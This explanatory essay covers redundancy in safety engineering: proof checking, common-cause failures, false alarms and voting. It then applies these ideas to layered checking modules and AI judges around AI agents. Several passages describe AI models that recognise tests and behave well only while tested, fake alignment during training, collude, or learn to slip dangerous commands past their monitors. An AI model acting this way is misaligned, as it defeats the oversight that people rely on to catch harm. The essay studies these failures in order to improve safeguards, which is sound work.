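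As Freer and Subramanian (2026) explain in *Lean*, a small trusted program called the kernel checks Lean proofs, so people don't need to read a proof to trust it. They still have to check that the theorem's formal statement means what they think it means. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) give a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis, written for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

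The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in a joint statement, reprinted in IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026). Experts had vetted Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that version. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. They worked from an inert copy because malicious code in Lean or in a proof's own files can compromise the verification, as *Verifying leangoppa* (2023) had warned.

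A forum reader asked who would prove the theorem provers correct. Part of the answer is to use several of them. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes that Lean has had bugs, but that a bug in one version of the kernel is unlikely to be in another. The Knight–Leveson experiment is a reason not to rely only on different versions having different bugs. Some checkers also come with a formal proof, assuming only standard set theory, that they cannot accept a false theorem, and this proof doesn't depend on different programmers making different mistakes.

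### What a proof leaves open

A computer-checked proof removes nearly all doubt about the calculation, but it can't show that the model matches the world. This doesn't matter for the Riemann hypothesis, which is about numbers, but it does for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI's 2026 solution to a famous problem about these equations is also fully formulated in Lean, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (Computational Complexity, 2026). It proves that the equations can produce infinite speeds. No real fluid flows infinitely fast, so the equations don't describe real fluids in those cases.

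Proofs about software have a similar gap. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) translates working cryptographic code into Lean, where AI systems prove that it meets a mathematical specification. Lean's kernel catches any mistake in their proofs. But the guarantee applies to the original code only if the translation is faithful, and it is useful only if the specification describes what users need. Cryptographers can often write such a specification, but for a module that must block every dangerous command, someone would first have to define "dangerous" in a formal language.

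Kornai acknowledges a gap of this kind in the plan to formalize Gewirth's argument. Even if the proof were flawless, a machine might not recognise humans as agents whose freedom it has to respect. It might also fail to act on a conclusion it accepts, as people often do.

According to Lean's website, engineers at Amazon's cloud business prove security properties of a model of Cedar, a language for deciding who may access what. Because the working software may differ from the model, they also run both on the same inputs and compare the results. These tests can reveal mismatches that the proof can't, but only for the inputs tried.

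### Two arguments for one claim

Safety engineers combined proof and testing long before Lean existed. They call this a multi-legged argument, in which each leg is a separate line of reasoning. At Sizewell B, for example, assessors considered both how the developers had produced the protection software and how the finished program performed. In *Multi-Legged Arguments* (2003), Bloomfield and Littlewood began a mathematical theory of how much confidence a second leg adds. They gave a later version in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (2004).

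Suppose testing would give 90% confidence in a claim if its assumptions were true, and there is a 10% chance that they are false. Bloomfield and Littlewood assume the worst, that the claim is false whenever the assumptions are. The total doubt is then 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.19, which leaves 81% confidence. More tests could reduce the first term but not the second.

Now add a proof that the software has no faults, whose assumptions also have a 10% chance of being false. If they are true, the claim is certain. If they are false, the assessor still has the tests. With r for the probability that both sets of assumptions are false, the doubt is at most

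0.1 × (0.1 − r) + r.

If we instead add a second set of tests with different assumptions, the doubt is at most 0.1 × (1 − r) + r. This bound is cautious because it assumes that two sound sets of tests are no better than one.

| Chance that both sets of assumptions are false | Two sets of tests | Proof and tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent) | 89.1% | 98.1% |
| 5% | 85.5% | 94.5% |
| 10% (always false together) | 81% | 90% |

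The proof alone gives 90% confidence, so in the last row the tests add nothing to it.

Bloomfield and Littlewood think independence is as hard to justify for arguments as for programs. If the testers misunderstood how people will use the system, whoever wrote the formal specification may well have misunderstood it too. People who check someone else's work can also make the same mistakes. In the 1940s, the physicist Sin-Itiro Tomonaga's team found an error in a published calculation by Sidney Dancoff, but only after making the same error themselves.

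Adding a second leg to a safety argument can lower confidence in its claim. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled an argument with a testing leg and a verification leg. In one example, each leg alone left a 12% doubt about the claim and the two together left 4.5%. In another, 10,006 tests without a failure gave 99.96% confidence, but a successful verification reduced it to 96.7%. They assumed that a program is more likely to pass verification if the specification is wrong. Passing therefore raised the doubt about the specification from 0.04% to 3.7%, and a wrong specification made a poor system more likely. Littlewood and Wright concede that some of the beliefs in this example look unrealistic, and they don't claim that real experts would run into the problem.

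*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) multiplies the doubts left by separate legs of an argument only when the legs are independent. If testing leaves a 5% doubt and analysis of the code leaves 10%, together they leave 0.5%, or 99.5% confidence. Without independence, the assessor can rely only on the better leg, which gives 95%. If the assessor is 90% sure that the legs are diverse enough, Bloomfield and Rushby multiply 99.5% by 90% and get about 89.5%, which is less than testing gives alone. This seems too harsh if only independence is in doubt, since the better leg would still give 95% without it. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

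The physicists Giddings and Mangano gave three arguments that black holes produced by the Large Hadron Collider would not endanger the Earth. First, any such black holes would decay at once. If they didn't decay, they could be dangerous only if they also shed their electric charge quickly, which is unlikely under current physics. If they did shed it quickly, any kind able to consume the Earth quickly would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues consider the combination much stronger than any one of the arguments, because each later argument covers cases in which the earlier ones fail.

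For the four checking modules, suppose the owners have two arguments for independence, each with a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong. If the arguments' flaws are independent, both arguments are wrong with probability 10⁻⁶. In that case the modules fail together on at most 1% of dangerous commands, so this possibility adds at most 10⁻⁸ to the risk, which equals the entire target. If a tenth of the flaws are common to both arguments, the added risk rises to about 10⁻⁶, and a third argument with those shared flaws would not reduce it.

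## What an added safeguard costs

An added safeguard can block safe actions or cause accidents of its own. The formula accounts only for the chance that all the safeguards fail together, not for these effects. So adding one more safeguard than the formula requires is not always the cautious choice for designers who are unsure of their figures.

### False alarms

Suppose each checking module wrongly blocks 2% of good commands, independently of the others. If any module can block a command, a good command gets past four modules with probability 0.98⁴, or about 92%, so the system blocks about 8% of good commands. With twenty modules, the number needed when 1% of dangerous commands were hard, it blocks about 33%. Dependence between the modules' errors reduces this percentage. If all the modules block the same good commands, the system blocks only 2%, however many modules it has.

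Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* describes safeguards that are in parallel for stopping an accident as being in series for letting normal work continue, because a false trip by any one of them interrupts the work.

False alarms can be dangerous as well as expensive. An airbag that inflates while someone is driving can cause a crash, and restarting a plant after a needless shutdown is riskier than leaving it running. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, adds that operators who stop trusting a safeguard may bypass it. If the owners of the four modules switch them all off for one hour a year, about one dangerous command in 8,800 goes unchecked, which is more than 10,000 times the target of 10⁻⁸ per demand.

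In 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill on its approach to Guam, and 228 of the 254 people on board died. A ground-based system should have warned controllers that the aircraft was too low. According to BAAA, an air accident archive, a software change made after complaints about false alarms had left that system useless. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, a review of the accident, mainly blames the crew but lists the agency's inhibition of the warning system as a contributing factor.

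In July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other protesters broke into Y-12, an American nuclear weapons site, and reached the building that holds most of the country's highly enriched uranium. Alarms sounded, but POGO's *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades* reports that guards ignored them because false alarms were routine and the cameras covering the area were broken.

### Making safeguards agree

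Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring two modules to agree before the system blocks a command. Let p be the probability that a module misses a dangerous command and q the probability that it blocks a good one. If any one of three modules can block a command, the system misses p³ of dangerous commands and blocks about 3q of good ones. If two of the three must agree, it misses about 3p² and blocks about 3q². The table uses p = 1% and q = 2%, and assumes the modules err independently.

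| Modules that must flag a command | Dangerous commands missed | Good commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The only module | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 2.0% |
| Any one of three | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.9% |
| Any two of three | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.12% |
| Any one of four | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.8% |
| Any two of six | 6.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.57% |

Two of three is safer than a single module and gives fewer false alarms. The same is true of two of six compared with one of four, so owners who can afford two more modules don't have to give up one benefit to get the other.

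Voting compares even better when the modules share some causes of failure. If 5% of each module's misses and 5% of its false alarms come from causes common to all three, blocking a command when any one module flags it misses 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ of dangerous commands, and requiring two flags misses 7.7 × 10⁻⁴. Voting then misses about 1.5 times as many dangerous commands, compared with 300 times as many if failures were independent, and it still cuts false alarms from 5.7% to 0.2%. This calculation somewhat favors voting because it leaves out causes that disable only two modules. The share of failures with a common cause may also differ between misses and false alarms. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a stuck valve actuator, which can keep a valve from closing but can't make it close by mistake.

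Voting also requires a device to count the votes, and every module depends on it. If that device fails to pass on a block once in 10,000 demands, it adds 10⁻⁴ to the risk, raising the two-of-six arrangement's total from about 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻⁴. In Ye's example of a shutdown system, three pressure sensors vote and either of two valves can stop the flow, but a single logic unit connects the sensors to the valves.

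Copying the voting device doesn't solve the problem, because something then has to choose between the copies. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009), a study of how aviation regulators treat redundancy (the use of backups), quotes an admission in a report to the FAA that some of these mechanisms "just have to work correctly". They don't always work correctly, however. In 2005, a Boeing 777 leaving Perth suddenly pitched upwards after an accelerometer failed. The accelerometer had a backup, but the designers had assumed that a failed one would produce no voltage, and this one produced a high voltage that the computer mishandled.

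### Safeguards that cause accidents

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure, because extra guards can introduce a hidden shared cause of failure, rely on one another too much, or encourage riskier behaviour.

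Sagan explains the first danger with aircraft engines, in a passage reprinted in Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)*. An extra engine can keep an aircraft flying when the others stop, but it can also explode. Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy all the other engines. If failures are rare, two engines are then only about 20% safer than one, and three are about 20% more dangerous than one.

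In a milder example from Downer, each engine has a one in ten chance of failing during a flight, one failure in ten destroys the aircraft, and any one working engine is enough to fly. The chance of losing the aircraft is 10% with one engine, 2.8% with two, 3.0% with three and 3.9% with four. Real engines are far more reliable, but according to Sagan, Boeing used the same kind of analysis to conclude that the 777 would be safer with two engines than with three or more.

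For a guard force, the equivalent of an exploding engine is a guard who secretly works for the attackers. Bunn (2004) argues in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* that a larger force can also contain a traitor better. One traitor among five guards facing three attackers could be disastrous, but one among twenty should make little difference. A larger force also has enough people that nobody has to work alone on a critical task.

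### People who rely on one another

Human reviewers, unlike mechanical safeguards, may become less careful when they know they have backups. Two independent reviewers who each miss 1% of dangerous commands will both miss 1 in 10,000. If a third joins and each of the three then misses 5%, still independently, all three will miss 1.25 in 10,000, slightly more than the original two missed.

Carroll (2004), in *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle*, describes a case in which two American fighter pilots each had to identify a pair of helicopters. The second pilot couldn't see them clearly and reported only that there were two. Each pilot assumed that the other had identified them correctly, and they shot down both helicopters, which were American. Sagan calls this kind of relying on each other "social shirking".

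Such cases show that shirking happens but not how strong it is, and the effect of adding guards depends on its strength. Bunn examines Sagan's model, which gives a lone guard a 75% chance of stopping an attack and takes 15 percentage points off every guard's chance for each guard added. With six guards, each one's chance is zero. Bunn finds it more plausible that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by a fixed proportion. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds.

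| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Each loses 15% | Each loses 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 10 | 0% | 85% | 99.8% |

No public data showed which column is closest to the truth. Effectiveness might even rise at first as guards are added, since guards who expect to lose a fight may run away. Bunn recommends measuring the effect in the mock attacks that American nuclear sites already hold.

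Apostolakis (2004), in *Redundancy and nuclear security*, objects that redundancy in Sagan's sense has little relevance to nuclear security. One reason is that a single guard often can't stop an attack, and in those cases the guards aren't separate safeguards.

### Riskier use

Sagan's last argument is that people take more risks when they think a system is safer. The main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, launched in January 1986. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, warned that cold weather might keep a rubber seal from closing a joint in time. Four senior managers at the company supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal behind the first. The cold stiffened both seals, and the shuttle was destroyed.

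The managers' later statements support Sagan's account. But the official inquiry put more weight on pressure to launch, and the sociologist Diane Vaughan put more on procedures that had gradually made risky operations seem normal. One decision can't show how often a backup has this effect.

Riskier use raises the formula's demand rate f, the frequency of dangerous commands. If the modules are independent, a third module cuts the risk by a factor of 100, so dangerous commands would have to become 100 times as frequent to cancel the benefit. If 5% of failures have shared causes, the third module cuts the risk by only 15%, and an 18% increase in dangerous commands cancels the benefit.

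In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated all three of Sagan's mechanisms for a guard force. Only the shared cause, infiltration by terrorists, made security fall as the force grew. Shirking wasted guards and made infiltration more damaging. Riskier behaviour didn't reduce security by itself, but it left the system more vulnerable to infiltration. These results depend on how strong Ghaffarzadegan assumed each effect to be, so they test Sagan's logic but don't show how often such failures occur.

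### Complexity and proof

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued more broadly that each backup adds parts, and that each part can affect others in ways nobody predicted. He thought the space shuttle had so many backups that even its designers could not fully understand it. The evidence comes mostly from case histories. For example, Downer cites Sagan's finding that false signals from safety devices and backups in the American missile-warning system nearly started nuclear wars. Case histories show that backups can cause accidents, but they leave out most of the accidents that backups prevent. Perrow did not reject redundancy, and wrote that four engines are better than two.

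Downer is more concerned with what redundancy lets manufacturers prove. Tests can't confirm that a system meets the FAA's figure of one failure in a billion hours, but a manufacturer can show this on paper by multiplying the failure probabilities of separate systems. Downer argues that this almost forces designers to add backups, even where a simpler design might be safer.

The calculation also depends on wording that regulators interpret differently. American and European regulators had identical rules on separating the redundant wiring in the Boeing 747-400, but the Europeans read them more strictly and made Boeing redesign it. As a result, there are now two versions of the aircraft. A formula that assumes independence gives the same result for both.

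### The record in aviation

Airliners depend on redundancy throughout and are extremely safe, which is hard to reconcile with any general claim that backups make systems more dangerous. Downer's *Book Review* of a study of airline safety notes that there were 51 fatal commercial accidents in 1929, and that at the same rate per mile there would be more than 7,000 a year today.

But it doesn't validate the multiplication. Downer thinks regulators rely much more on experience with earlier aircraft, and keep new ones safe by requiring them to closely resemble their predecessors. Newer technologies have no such record, so their regulators have to rely more on the calculations.

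Aviation has also learned from cases where backups failed together. In 1982, volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747 near Jakarta. The industry had considered this so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of a four-engine failure as an instrument fault. The engines restarted once the aircraft left the ash cloud. On a Lockheed L-1011, the same maintenance staff left the oil seals out of all three engines. Airlines flying twin-engine aircraft on long ocean routes must now have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine.

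Hoepfer, Saleh and Marais (2009) argue in *On the value of redundancy subject to common-cause failures* that blanket criticism of redundancy is misguided. Whether another backup is worth having depends on how common shared causes of failure are, how many backups the system already has, and what the new one costs.

### The marginal test

In *How Much Redundancy is too Much Redundancy?*, Harden (2017) gives a NASA example of a spacecraft with up to eight communication lines, any one of which is enough. Each line fails once in 1,000 missions. Harden uses rates of shared failure from nuclear plants because spaceflight data are lacking. Two lines fail together once in 14,300 missions, three once in 24,300, four once in 39,700 and eight once in 233,200. Harden notes that each line after the fourth removes less than 1% of the risk of a single line, which is a good reason to stop at four if weight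 and money are limited. But the last four lines still cut the remaining risk almost sixfold, which could matter if the target is strict.

To decide whether to add a safeguard, the owners should compare the risk it removes with the risk it adds. Let Jₙ be the probability that all n safeguards fail on a demand, including through shared causes, and let h be the number of catastrophes a year that the new safeguard would itself cause. With f demands a year, adding it makes the system safer only if

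f × (Jₙ − Jₙ₊₁) > h.

If the added safeguard passes, the owners can divide its yearly cost by the difference between the two sides to get the cost per catastrophe prevented.

Suppose the system issues 100 dangerous commands and 10,000 good ones a year. Suppose also that any one module can block a command, that 5% of each module's misses have causes shared by all modules, and that each wrongly blocked command has a one in a million chance of causing a catastrophe, perhaps during a restart.

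| Module added | Catastrophes prevented a year | Extra good commands blocked a year | Catastrophes caused a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | 0.94 | 196 | 0.00020 |
| Third | 0.0089 | 192 | 0.00019 |
| Fourth | 0.000085 | 188 | 0.00019 |

The third module clearly improves safety, but the fourth causes more than twice as many catastrophes as it prevents. With three modules, cutting the shared fraction from 5% to 2.5% would prevent 0.025 catastrophes a year, about 300 times as many as a fourth module would.

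The owners need best estimates for this comparison, as they do when choosing between hazards, because upper bounds exaggerate what a new module would achieve. If the modules really miss 0.3% of dangerous commands instead of 1%, the third module prevents about one-eleventh as many catastrophes as shown in the table but causes just as many false alarms.

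## Checking modules and layered safeguards for AI systems

Companies that run AI agents, which carry out tasks using software tools, already put checking modules around them. An agent can delete a database with one command, so before a command runs, the operator may compare it with a list of written rules, ask one or more AI models to judge it, and sometimes ask a person. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, notes that people usually justify such a stack by saying that the modules' miss rates multiply. The arithmetic is the same as for relief valves, but each of its assumptions is harder to establish for checking modules.

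### Risk limits for AI

Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024), in *Affirmative safety*, propose that regulators set a limit for each kind of AI risk and that developers have to show they stay below it. Their example limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons, major cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems; 1 in 10,000 for dangerous misinformation; and 1 in 1,000 for severe economic shocks.

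These limits don't specify whether they apply to a year or a model's whole lifetime, or to one developer or the whole industry. If ten developers are each allowed a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000, the total could reach 1 in 10,000 a year, or about 1% over a century. Kent's question about colliders is also useful here. If loss of control would kill everyone, a risk of 1 in 100,000 means about 80,000 expected deaths. Even as a yearly limit, 1 in 100,000 is 100 times looser than the British threshold for a fuel-storage accident that would kill 11 to 50 people.

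The European Union's AI law of 2024 sorts applications into four levels of risk, from minimal to unacceptable. The levels depend mainly on what an application is for, so they don't give an engineer a value for T. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, suggest a rough numerical scale, from 10⁻³ for weak assurance to 10⁻⁹ for strong, and perhaps 10⁻¹² where people speak of existential risk. They call these figures speculative.

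American drivers have slightly more than ten fatal accidents per billion miles, or about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 30 mph. Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, said that making self-driving cars ten times safer would be nowhere near enough. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may want them to be 100 or even 1,000 times safer, or 3 × 10⁻⁹ to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ fatal accidents per hour, which is close to aviation's limit for a single failure condition. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2024), they argue that setting such limits is a political question because it depends on who bears the risk and who benefits.

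Heavier use of an AI system only modestly increases the number of modules it needs. Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day and one in a million is dangerous, which makes about 365,000 demands a year. To meet a target of 10⁻⁵ a year, the service needs six independent modules at u = 0.01, two more than in the original example. Finding an upper bound on the demand rate is harder, because people who want to misuse the service can send as many requests as they like, and the guarded AI may produce dangerous commands more often in new situations.

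### Bounds on what an AI system will do

For conventional software, engineers can reduce testing by studying the design. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, an assessor who is already 95% confident that a program has no faults, and then sees it run for n hours without failing, can expect about another 10n hours without a failure. If an aircraft's software has to run for 100,000 hours without failing in its first year of service, 10,000 hours of testing may be enough. A first year without failures then provides evidence for the second.

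The 95% has to come from understanding how the program works. An AI model acquires most of its behaviour through training on examples, not from code that engineers write, and nobody can yet understand the trained model well enough to say that it has no faults. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore doubt that this shortcut can be used for AI components, which leaves testers with something close to the rule of three.

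Tests of AI models have a further weakness. A relief valve works the same way in a test as in service, but an AI model may recognise a test and behave well only until it is over, as Yoshua Bengio points out in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*. If a model does this, the tests are not a random sample of the demands in service, and no number of clean results gives a valid bound on the probability of failure.

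Testers can try to extrapolate to behaviour too rare to observe. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, so testers can calculate, without running a prompt a million times, that it has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a particular harmful answer. They can then plot how the highest probability they find rises as they try more prompts, and extend the curve to the number of prompts they expect once the system is in use. This assumes the curve keeps its shape and users send the same sorts of prompts as the testers did.

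Bloomfield and Rushby illustrate a reason for caution with an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman. Suppose one system has 100 serious faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 million demands. Another has 100,000 faults, each of which causes a failure once in 100 billion. Both systems fail about once in a million demands. After a billion demands, engineers will have seen practically every fault in the first system but only about 1% of those in the second. If they repair the faults they have seen, the first system becomes almost perfect but the second hardly improves. Bloomfield and Rushby expect AI to be more like the second system.

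Another approach is to estimate the probability from the model's internal structure. Suppose a disastrous answer requires 20 internal features to be strongly active at once, and each is strongly active on 1% of inputs. If the features were independent, the probability would be 0.01²⁰ = 10⁻⁴⁰. But an unusual input that activates one may well activate the others. Bounds that are guaranteed to hold however the features depend on each other tend to become too loose to be useful after a few layers of a neural network, so this approach is more likely to produce a best estimate than an upper bound.

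### A bound for each action

Bengio and six colleagues propose calculating an upper bound on the probability of harm each time an AI system is about to act, and blocking the action if the bound is too high. To do this, they weight many hypotheses about how the world works by how well each explains past data, and search for one that is plausible but cautious.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that an agent proposes an action and three hypotheses fit the data. The first has a weight of 90% and puts the chance of harm at one in a million. The second has a weight of 9.9% and puts it at one in 1,000, and the third has a weight of 0.1% and puts it at one in two. If the guardrail uses the highest chance of harm among hypotheses with a weight of at least 1%, the bound is one in 1,000. If it also includes the third hypothesis, the bound is one in two and the guardrail will almost certainly block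 the action. Designers have to set the cut-off low enough to include real dangers but high enough that the guardrail doesn't block nearly everything. Bengio lists excessive caution among the open problems.

The bound is valid only if the true hypothesis is among those considered and started with a reasonable weight. The weights must also be right, and Bengio and colleagues could calculate them exactly only in toy examples. For realistic problems, they would train a neural network to approximate them. Someone also has to define harm precisely enough to calculate its probability, although Bengio hopes that a model could learn to interpret a definition in ordinary language. An advantage of the approach is that more computing power should improve the approximations.

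These bounds can be added up even if the failures aren't independent. If an agent takes a million actions a year, each with a bound of 10⁻⁹, the expected number of catastrophes is at most 10⁻³ a year. To reduce this to 10⁻⁶, the guardrail would have to block any action with a bound above 10⁻¹². A neural network that estimates probabilities would need to be extremely accurate to justify a bound that small, and Bengio warns that the agent might learn to find loopholes in the network.

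### When an attacker chooses the inputs

A failure rate is an average over inputs, weighted by how often each one occurs, and an attacker can change those weights. If a module misses one command in a million, its failure rate on randomly chosen commands is 10⁻⁶, but an attacker who finds a command it misses can raise the rate to 1 by sending only that command.

The safety of a system with several modules depends on whether any dangerous command gets past all of them and how hard such a command is to find. If one dangerous command in 100 million gets through, someone sending them at random would need about 100 million attempts, but someone who learns from each refusal may need far fewer. An extra module can still make the search harder, but its miss rate in ordinary tests doesn't show how much harder.

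Testers often hire people to attack a system before its release. If these attackers fail, their failure is useful evidence, but the rule of three doesn't apply because their attempts are not a random sample of what later attackers will try. The guarded AI system can also be an attacker if it has learned to get commands past its checking modules.

### Techniques that fail under the same conditions

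AI companies increasingly describe their safety measures as layers. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind combines many techniques in its 2025 plan for technical AI safety and explicitly appeals to defence in depth against misuse, and that OpenAI lists defence in depth as a core principle. The reasoning is that no single technique is reliable enough, but a catastrophe happens only if all of them fail at once.

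Dung and Mai give the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. If the techniques are independent, the probability that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰. If they are perfectly correlated, it is 0.1, the same as for a single technique. A 1% chance that they are perfectly correlated rather than independent raises the probability that all ten fail from 10⁻¹⁰ to about one in 1,000 (0.99 × 10⁻¹⁰ + 0.01 × 0.1).

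To see how much real techniques have in common, Dung and Mai compared seven ways of making AI systems behave as people intend:

- Human feedback trains a model on people's ratings of its answers.
- AI feedback uses ratings from another model, which follows written principles.
- Weak-to-strong training uses a less capable supervisor to train a more capable model.
- Debate has two AI systems argue in front of a human judge.
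- Iterated amplification has a person split hard tasks among weaker AI systems, then trains a stronger one on the results.
- Representation engineering adjusts a model's internal representations of concepts such as honesty.
- Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own.

They then judged whether each technique might fail under seven conditions.

| Condition | Techniques that may fail | Unclear |
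|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost of safety | Iterated amplification, Scientist AI | Debate |
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | |
| AI systems collude | AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
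| Training on a narrow bad task causes wider misbehaviour | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong, debate | |
| Good behaviour in training doesn't carry over safely to new situations | All except Scientist AI | |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training have the same weaknesses, and human feedback shares all of them except collusion. These three techniques fit most easily into current training methods, but because their weaknesses overlap, a developer who combined only these three would reduce risk much less than multiplying their failure probabilities suggests. Debate and representation engineering look like a better pair, because only the last condition may defeat both. Representation engineering and Scientist AI share no failure condition, but Dung and Mai say it is unclear whether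 Scientist AI can be combined with today's training methods.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and some of the entries are debatable. They write that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but their table lists it as prone to neither. The table also doesn't show how likely each condition is, or how often a technique fails when the condition holds. It covers only ways of designing and training a model, not monitoring or other safeguards that work after training, which Dung and Mai consider promising additional layers. Their results therefore don't show how well a plan like Google DeepMind's would work as a whole.

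### How often AI models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of language models to multiple-choice questions. In one set of 71 models, where each question had three wrong answers, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed more often when wrong, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. One pair from different companies chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

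The 60% figure can't go into the formula for safeguards, because it measures whether two wrong answers match, not how often both models are wrong. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) came closer to measuring how often both are wrong in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, where they asked AI judges which of two answers was better. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were each right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. If two judges are each wrong 8% of the time, that correlation means both are wrong on about 4.8% of questions, compared with 0.64% if their errors were independent.

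Weaker models made more varied mistakes. Hossain and colleagues calculate that six leading models provided about as much evidence as 1.9 independent judges, and that adding five weaker ones raised this to 3.8. But the three leading models voting alone were right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for all eleven, so diversity did not make up for the weaker models' lower accuracy.

A low measured correlation can also be misleading. When Hossain and colleagues changed the reference answers to simulate a weakness shared by some of the judges, the correlation between the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07. Ten judges then seemed equivalent to 6.0 independent ones instead of 3.4, although their majority decisions had become less reliable. Using a different kind of AI judge may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models repeated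 nearly all the confident errors of a specialised decision model.

Yang's experiment is the most relevant to checking modules. It used 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of them dangerous enough to block. One module was a set of 174 written rules for detecting suspicious patterns in the text, and the others were AI judges.

| Pair of modules | Missed separately | Both miss, if independent | Both missed |
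|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two AI judges | 10.5% each | 1.1% | 5.2% |

The rules and the judge failed together about as often as multiplying their separate failure rates would predict, while the two judges failed together almost five times as often as that method would predict. In a stricter count that treats a request for human review as a miss, four AI judges together missed 19 of the 560 dangerous actions. Adding the rules reduced this to two.

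These results favour mixing written rules with AI judges, but they don't prove that the two are independent. None of the four pairs of rules and judge passed the statistical test for independence that Yang had set in advance. The results also don't support a claim of very low risk. Two misses in 560 give a 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound of about 1.1%, more than a million times the target of 10⁻⁸ per demand.

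The rules also did well partly because their developers had tuned them on most of the test actions. They missed 52.9% of dangerous actions in a set covering cloud computing and other areas they did not target. When Yang used a version with extra rules for cloud systems, the rules alone missed 20% fewer dangerous actions, but the full stack caught nothing new because the judges had already caught those cases.

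Yang's results also depend on what counts as a miss. One judge often referred cases to human review instead of deciding them. Its miss rate was 1.4% if those referrals counted as catches and 9.8% if they didn't. The higher figure applies to an operator with nobody available to review the referred cases.

Self-driving cars face the same difficulty in recognising objects. Bloomfield and Rushby report evidence that several neural networks together recognise objects more reliably than one, but say that engineers have no good way to show how much this helps in a particular car. Some situations are hard for every network. In San Francisco, a human-driven car threw a pedestrian under a self-driving taxi, which dragged the victim several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any set of tests would have included this event.

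Using different kinds of sensors doesn't help if the software combines their data badly. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle across the road. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The sensors detected the pedestrian more than five seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, so it never correctly predicted the pedestrian's path.

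### Guarding AI with simpler systems

Bloomfield and Rushby would place as little trust as possible in the AI. They want a simpler system outside it, built and tested by conventional methods, to check what it does and step in when necessary. For example, an AI system could fly a drone while an ordinary navigation system checks that it stays inside its permitted airspace and takes over if it doesn't. A safeguard this simple might have no faults, so Littlewood and Rushby's argument about possibly perfect safeguards could apply to it.

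Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply two failure probabilities of 10⁻⁴ and claim a combined probability of 10⁻⁸. They would use additional AI layers mainly to reduce how often the simple guard has to act. Similarly, one system in a nuclear plant keeps the reactor within safe limits so that the emergency shutdown system rarely has to act. The case for safety then depends on the simple guard at the end, and the layers before it make its crude interventions rare enough to tolerate.

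The approach is harder to apply when the guard has to interpret its surroundings. A self-driving car can have a conventional emergency braking system, but braking doesn't prevent every kind of accident, and excessive braking causes other accidents. A better guard would need to recognise pedestrians and traffic signs, which usually requires AI. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that such a guard can have only weak assurance.

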